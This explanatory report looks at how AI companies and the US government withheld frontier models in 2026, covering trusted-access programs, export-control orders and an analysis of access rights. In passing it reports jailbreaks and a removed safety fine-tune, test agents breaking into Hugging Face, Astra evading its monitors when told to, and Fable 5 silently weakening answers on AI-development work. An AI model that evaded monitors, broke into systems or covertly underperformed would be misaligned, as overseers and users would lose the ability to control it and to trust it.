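# Public access to frontier AI and the withholding of dangerous technologies

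## What would a right of access to frontier AI be a right to?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. In 2026, AI companies and the US government began withholding some of these models from the public for security reasons, and some of the people denied access argued that they had a right to it.

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes how the programmer Simon Willison used Claude Fable 5 to fix a bug on 11 June 2026, two days after the American company Anthropic released the model. He gave it a screenshot of a web page with a stray scrollbar and a one-line instruction, then left his computer. When he came back, the model was opening browser windows and taking screenshots of them. It then wrote and ran a small web server to collect measurements. The fix took two lines of code. The session would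 have cost about $12 at full price, but his $100-a-month subscription covered it. The next evening he ran a script that sent the model a greeting once a minute. The log he published shows a reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error message a minute later (Willison, 2026). He had no access to Fable 5 on 13 June, because the US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it and the company had complied by switching it off for everybody.

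Whether he lost something he had a right to depends on what he had. His subscription gave him permission to send messages to the model, but he never had the model itself, and the company that ran it could stop answering.

### From a chat window to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 only as hosted access, which means customers use it over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Most people use a hosted model through a chat window. Programmers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers.

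The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes access as a scale, from models that a company keeps for its own use to models that anyone may download, study and change. Some companies give customers deeper access by letting them fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, go further and let anyone download the weights. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

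The same model can also come with more or fewer safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. In June Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also screen for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it to the members of Project Glasswing, its program for selected defenders of important software.

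Anthropic split the model this way because much expert knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for protection or research as well as for attack. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw in a program may ask the model the same question as an attacker who wants to exploit it, so a filter based only on the question will sometimes block the engineer. Anthropic made its classifiers strict and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. The scrollbar session was evidently one of these, since Willison reports that Fable 5 ran into a safeguard partway through and Opus 4.8 finished the job.

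Safeguards can also fail to block what they should. A jailbreak gets a model to answer despite its safeguards, often through a carefully worded prompt. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first attempt. The company conceded that preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible.

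So customers of Fable 5 do not get all of the model's capabilities, and cannot always tell when some are being withheld. Anthropic promised to inform users whenever a classifier passed their request to Opus 4.8. But the model's 319-page technical documentation disclosed that Fable 5 would weaken its answers to requests for work on frontier AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers were protesting about this within hours of the launch. These researchers already had access to the model in the ordinary sense. They wanted full-strength answers, or at least to know when they were not getting them, and a right to "use the model" might include neither.

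A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off a customer, repair the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can also train away its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Websites that distribute a model can take it down, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined people can still find copies elsewhere. If the programmer had been running a downloaded model on his own machine, his script would have kept getting answers on the evening of 12 June. The answers would have come from a weaker model, since Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models up to a year behind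 the best closed ones.

A demand for "access" is incomplete until the person making it specifies certain details. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, name three: which part of the model (such as its outputs, weights or training data), what kind of use (querying, inspecting or fine-tuning it), and which group of people. They warn against treating access as a single scale from closed to open, because what people can do with one component of one model may not be possible with another.

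It is also unclear how a right of access would apply as new models come out. By November, Anthropic had twice released a successor to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, against 32.4% for the version just before it. A right to Fable 5 would by then have been a right to an outdated model, while a right to the best model on sale would cover a different model every few months, and the company that owed it could hardly know in advance what it had promised.

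### Released, and still out of reach

A company can release a model that many people cannot use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility. A developer makes a model available by releasing it, but the model is accessible only to people who have the money, equipment and skill to use it, and only if it works for their purpose and in their language.

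When Fable 5 came back in July, for example, price was the first obstacle. From 20 July, according to Willison (2026), subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it for up to half of their usage limit, while those paying $20 had to buy credits on top of their subscription. Anthropic has since eased these terms. By November it listed the $20 plan among those with access to Fable 5.2, and it charged API customers $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for the original Fable 5 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

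Payment alone does not secure everything on the list. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work triggers the safeguards must apply to a verification program before Anthropic will adjust those safeguards. Access can also depend on nationality. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers who are Canadian nationals working from Canada. Under the June order, those developers could not have used Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept it running for Americans.

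When a model's weights are open, the obstacle to using it becomes computing power. In early 2025 anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running even a compressed version took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Prices and models have changed since, but the figures show why a student may get more out of a closed model at a few dollars per million tokens than out of an open one that she can download but cannot run. If she has a complaint, it is about a lack of resources, which publishing the weights would not fix.

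### Claim-rights, liberties and immunities

The word "right" is as imprecise as "access". The American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained in 1913 that judges used it for several legal relations and then drew conclusions that did not follow. He proposed identifying, for every supposed right, the other party and that party's legal position.

One person has a *claim-right* against another exactly when the other owes him a duty. If a buyer has a claim-right to delivery, the seller must deliver. A person has a *liberty*, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something when he has no duty to refrain from it. This liberty alone does not oblige anyone to help him. Hohfeld borrowed an example in which the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to let him. The guest does no wrong by eating the salad, and the owners do no wrong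 if they snatch the bowl away.

Hohfeld's other relations concern changes in the rules. A *power* is the ability to change someone's legal position, for instance by signing a contract or issuing a valid order. A person has an *immunity* when someone else, such as an official, lacks the power to change that person's legal position in a particular respect. If an order exceeds the official's power, the person's duties and liberties stay the same, although the person may need a court to establish that.

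With these terms it becomes easier to separate three sentences that people run together when they say they have a right to a model.

Someone who says "The company must sell me the model" is asserting a claim-right, which exists only if the company has a duty to sell to them. A contract can impose that duty, within its terms, and a statute might too. In ethics, the duty might rest on an argument about what the company owes to others. The claim must also specify a price, because a company free to charge whatever it liked could meet its duty with an offer nobody would accept.

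"I may use what is sold" asserts a liberty. Fable 5's users had this liberty on 11 June, since the company permitted their use and no law forbade it. But it placed no duty on anyone else, so it didn't help them when the supply stopped. The programmer who kept sending the model a greeting every minute broke no rule, but Fable 5 was no longer available to respond.

"The government may not take it away" is harder to classify because it can mean two things. It may mean that the government lacks the legal power to order the company to stop, which is an immunity in Hohfeld's sense. Or it may mean that officials have a duty not to interfere, for example by threatening a company that has broken no law, which would be a claim-right against the government. Neither meaning requires the company to supply the model. If a court had struck down the June order the next morning, Anthropic could have restored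 Fable 5, but the ruling would not have required it to.

Legion's lawsuit against the US government combines several of these positions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company as having a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5. The contractual right is a claim-right, and the party that owes the duty is Anthropic, which Legion did not sue. The license is a liberty. Legion needs a different argument against the government, and it argues that the order exceeded the government's power under the Export Control Reform Act, which lets officials restrict exports of sensitive technology. This argument is awkward for any customer because the government addressed its order to Anthropic. The order most directly changed Anthropic's legal position, and the customer lost the model as a consequence.

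### Who could claim what from whom

Four groups have reason to want a withheld model. Consumers are the people and businesses that buy AI services. Researchers want to study the models or work with them. Here they include independent evaluators and security defenders, whom *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, treats as communities with their own needs. Competitors build rival models or products. "Other countries" covers residents, firms and governments outside the United States, where Anthropic and several other leading developers are based. A claimant can belong to more than one group. Legion, for example, is an American consumer with some staff abroad.

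A right of access could be held against companies or governments, and the same users of Fable 5 faced restrictions from both within a month. On 7 July, six days after the model came back, subscribers learned that they would have to pay extra for it from the following day. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) noted that this time the restriction was Anthropic's own. The company postponed the change after protests. An immunity against the government would not have helped subscribers that week, since only a duty on Anthropic could have kept the model in their plan. The June withdrawal was also partly Anthropic's decision. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off Americans as well.

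The table gives the main things each group could ask for, whether or not it has a good case.

| Claimant | From a company | From a government |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | A duty to sell them the model, or to go on supplying what they have paid for | No power to cut off a service they lawfully use |
| Researchers | A duty to give them more than ordinary customers get, such as fewer safeguards or the weights | Liberty to study models and publish what they find |
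| Competitors | A duty to deal with them on the same terms as other customers | A duty to make a dominant company supply its rivals |
| Other countries | A duty to serve them regardless of nationality | From the US government, a duty not to shut them out |

Companies appear here only as withholders, but they also have a complaint when a government stops them from selling. Anthropic made such a complaint in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it acts under a statute and through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. In Hohfeld's terms, Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power but objected to how the government had used it.

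## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest models?

AI companies were choosing who could use their models long before the June order. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

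OpenAI could choose only when to publish GPT-2's weights. A company that hosts its model can also give one customer access to a capability, deny it to another and change those decisions later. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic followed much the same sequence. They tested a new model internally and judged whether it had a dangerous capability. Then they chose a release route, admitted some users, monitored them and later admitted more.

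### Testing for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, to assess how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

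OpenAI tested its new model Astra on ExploitBench, in which models write attack code for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but the company worried that it might have been trained on the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level.

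Anthropic had similar evidence about Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's comparison with its earlier model Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The companies responded to these findings differently. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released Astra to the public within days and blocked only its most advanced cyber work. OpenAI had delayed Astra for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and considered them sufficient. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, had to catch the remaining 8.5%. In April, Anthropic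 had no safeguards that it trusted with a model this strong.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies then fell by 5% to 11% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would instead offer it to the members of Project Glasswing.

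Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover this use. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to use the model's capabilities before attackers obtained equivalent ones.

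On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. The US government took part in discussions about the expansion.

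Anthropic was thus selecting members by how much damage an attack on them would do to others. A small firm with a few thousand customers had little chance of qualifying, however much it feared an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing's roughly 200 members were not enough, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools.

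### One model, two products

In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough for general use. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although Anthropic did accept less precise safeguards to release the model so soon. It had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but it described Fable 5's as overly broad in biology and chemistry.

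In April, Anthropic decided who could use the model it later sold as both Fable and Mythos. From June anyone could pay for it, but Anthropic decided which subjects each customer could ask about. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many separate requests.

In August Anthropic added a way for companies on its Enterprise plan to use Mythos 5 without being able to instruct it. The model scanned their own code through a product called Claude Security, which returned a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that customers who only receive suggested repairs cannot ask the model for an attack.

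Anthropic also loosened the safeguards on the public version. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the company expected version 5.1 to interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users to see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

In October, Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access is for penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an approved organization can give it to up to 75 people. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people per organization.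 Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for this top tier. Members of Glasswing moved into it without a new review for the models they already used.

The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting price that API customers pay for Fable 5.2, so vetted users pay nothing extra for fewer safeguards. The two hardly differ outside the sensitive subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

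In April, Anthropic limited one of its models to about 50 organizations. Seven months later, an independent bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, and expect an answer in about two days.

### OpenAI's trusted access programs

A trusted access program gives vetted users access to a model or capability that a company withholds from others. OpenAI started one for security work two months before Glasswing, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It launched Daybreak in May. In August it added tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Trusted Access for Cyber now operates under the Daybreak name.

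Daybreak Blue makes several of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive cybersecurity work. Daybreak Red also covers authorized attacks and gives access to models that OpenAI built for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It warns that buying its products does not guarantee admission.

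Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organizations got Astra on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. For advanced cyber work, however, OpenAI admitted only a small group of testers and said that Daybreak Blue would come next. In November, Blue members still had Astra with its ordinary safeguards, and only Red organizations could use it with fewer refusals. OpenAI said it was working on extending that access to Blue but gave no date. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so independent researchers still lacked that access.

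OpenAI also monitors Astra itself while customers use it. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop a task when the model seems to be doing something nobody authorized. OpenAI admits that the classifiers will sometimes stop legitimate work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to try.

In April, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test on unpublished RNA sequences, in which the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes the worry that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

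The first customers for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind were companies and institutes in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI required them to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff on secure systems. Since 11 September, eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* mentions a separate route for academic labs at US universities. OpenAI also lets vetted organizations use its general models more freely for biology.

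A biologist working alone therefore has a harder time getting access than a security researcher working alone, who can at least apply to Daybreak Blue. Access also depends heavily on what counts as legitimate research. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), the Pakistani organization Digital Rights Foundation asked who defines this. OpenAI defines it for GPT-Rosalind.

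### What a refused applicant can do

The table compares the main programs as they stood in November 2026.

| Program | Who may apply | What the company checks | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations with paid accounts | Identity, type of security work, account security | Apply again after seven days |
| Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized Access | Organizations | Also background checks, control of devices and networks, and evidence of authorized testing work | Apply again after seven days; keep any lower tier already granted |
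| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults with an eligible paid plan; organizations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Try again if OpenAI offers another attempt |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification and access controls, with separate approval | Try again if OpenAI offers another attempt |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organizations with business agreements; US academic labs | Research purpose, oversight and security | OpenAI may consider the applicant for later access |

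Neither company describes an appeal in which someone else reviews the decision. In August OpenAI said that Daybreak verification did not allow retries or appeals. It now allows some people a second attempt, but still tells applicants that its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. This makes it hard for applicants to know what to correct.

One security researcher reported on OpenAI's user forum, in a thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that he had passed the identity check but OpenAI's program had still turned him away, while Anthropic's had admitted him at once. A colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's program after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a software bug, but support staff told him they could neither override nor explain the result. This is only one user's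 account, though OpenAI has admitted to a fault in its verification process. When it fixed that fault, it removed some people from Daybreak Blue and told them to reapply, without promising to readmit them.

Anthropic has been more open about its grounds for refusal. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* explained that Anthropic might refuse an organization because its main business was outside defense or because Anthropic could not confirm who it was. The company also considered whether a government could compel an organization to hand over its access, and was more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can learn something from this list, but cannot make Anthropic apply it in a particular way.

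Even after approving a user, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In Hohfeld's terms, approval gives the user a liberty that the company has the power to end.

### Insiders and models that stay inside

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it withheld most of the model's capabilities for only two months. In June, the model's users moved to Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which was about as capable outside the blocked subjects. Companies have withheld other models for longer. Meta announced Voicebox, a model that imitates voices, in June 2023 and kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse. A company can also hold back earlier, by not training a model. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after agents in one of its security tests broke into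 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then delayed some larger training runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements.

A company's own staff are normally the first to use a new model. Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5 before the company opened any biology program to outsiders, and they reported that parts of their drug design work went about ten times faster. They found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted, and Anthropic is investigating those candidates. An outside biologist who asked Fable 5 similar questions on launch day would mostly have received answers from the weaker Opus 4.8.

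Selected customers get access next. The payments company Stripe tried Fable 5 before its release and reported that the model had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Such trials also let companies test a model before a wider launch. OpenAI added an earlier check for Astra, which had to pass an evaluation of its behavior before the company's own staff could use it.

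### Safety, publicity and computing power

Some critics thought that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity, and Mythos Preview met the same suspicion. On the day of the announcement, Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a "great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had recently described a flood of AI-written security reports, many of them good. Willison also looked up one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found a recent fix to 27-year-old code. This is good evidence that the danger was real, though it cannot show how much the publicity mattered to Anthropic.

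The newsletter BEP Research argued that Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview mainly because of hardware constraints, citing the model's price as evidence. A company without enough chips to serve everyone would have a reason to present a shortage as caution. Anthropic said it was limiting the model for security reasons, because defenders needed time and a wide release had to wait for better safeguards.

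Anthropic has openly cited limited capacity at other times. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough computing power. That limit applied to how much people could use the model, whereas the safeguards covered only particular subjects and affected few sessions, so they can't have saved much computing power. The hardware explanation therefore fits the April decision much better than the split between Fable and Mythos. It also fits Astra poorly, since OpenAI reports that monitoring the model takes significant computing power.

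Commercial pressure can also lead companies to withhold less. Anthropic loosened its safeguards in September after customers complained about refusals. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

Being selected is worth money to customers too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. In August Anthropic began working with chosen partners to build Mythos 5 into the partners' products. Other security firms can apply to use Anthropic's less restricted models for their clients, but they need approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients instruct the model themselves.

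## How can a government keep a model from the public?

The US has no law written for keeping an AI model from the public, but in the summer of 2026 the government did so with an export-control letter to Anthropic and then a request to OpenAI. Both came within weeks of an executive order in which President Trump promised that review of new models would be voluntary.

### A voluntary review

Trump postponed an earlier version of the order, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before anyone else outside the company got it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced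 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its cyber capabilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order bars anyone from treating these provisions as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

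Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date for public release. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often described that period as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have the model to themselves. A company and the government could follow the order and never release the model more widely.

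However, the company would have to agree. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) that a president can create new penalties or licensing rules by executive order only if a statute already gives him the power. This order cites no such statute.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export control law, which bars sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons without a license. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the letter required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with financial and civil penalties for violations. The restriction applied to all foreign nationals,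 including those employed by Anthropic.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued for the government's records on AI review. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Willison's log shows Fable 5 still answering at least one customer more than four hours after the letter arrived.

The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Chicago. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions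 Remain*, says a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a jailbreak but disagreed about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the government imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

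Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's argument was about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other available tools already allow. The government has published no assessment that addresses this argument. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job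 of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce body.

An administration official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the aim, fixing the jailbreak would not have been enough, because the government wanted the same head start for defenders that Anthropic had sought through Project Glasswing.

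Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, which a federal judge found unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. The quarrel does not show that the jailbreak was harmless, but it is a reason to want independent evidence about it.

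The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. But the law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". He gave no criteria for reimposing them.

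### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead offered a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was doing this at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

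Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI had received only a request, so in Hohfeld's terms it still had the liberty to release GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. Customers who wanted the model that week went without it because OpenAI, under pressure, decided to hold it back. By the administration's account, it had also asked Anthropic to pause its release and had sent the export-control letter after Anthropic declined, so OpenAI could see that refusing might lead to a similar order.

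At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

### The list of trusted partners

Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI chose the members of Daybreak. By mid-July the administration was deciding which organizations could use the latest frontier models, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases.

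De Mooy reported roughly 100 approved organizations in early August and found no published criteria for approval. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

The most detailed evidence of how the list works is an index describing 30 documents that the government withheld in full. The government gave the index to Protect Democracy in October, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it. Twenty-eight of the documents are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that it had to keep the names secret because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a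 White House office.

This suggests that companies propose customers and the government approves them. The White House's denial could still be accurate if it refers only to public launches. But the companies no longer have the final say over who gets early access to a covered model.

An organization left off the government's list is worse off than one refused by Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies publish at least some requirements and accept applications, but the government has announced no way to apply. Protect Democracy argues that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, even though their code is among the software that needs defending.

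### Seven unpublished pages

The June order gave officials 60 days to write the voluntary framework. They finished a seven-page document dated 31 July, and on 4 August the White House went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish it, so companies that had not been invited did not know its contents.

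Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. During the government's 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models instead of early versions.

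OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference. The White House agreed. The three companies thus helped write rules that their smaller rivals and their customers could not read.

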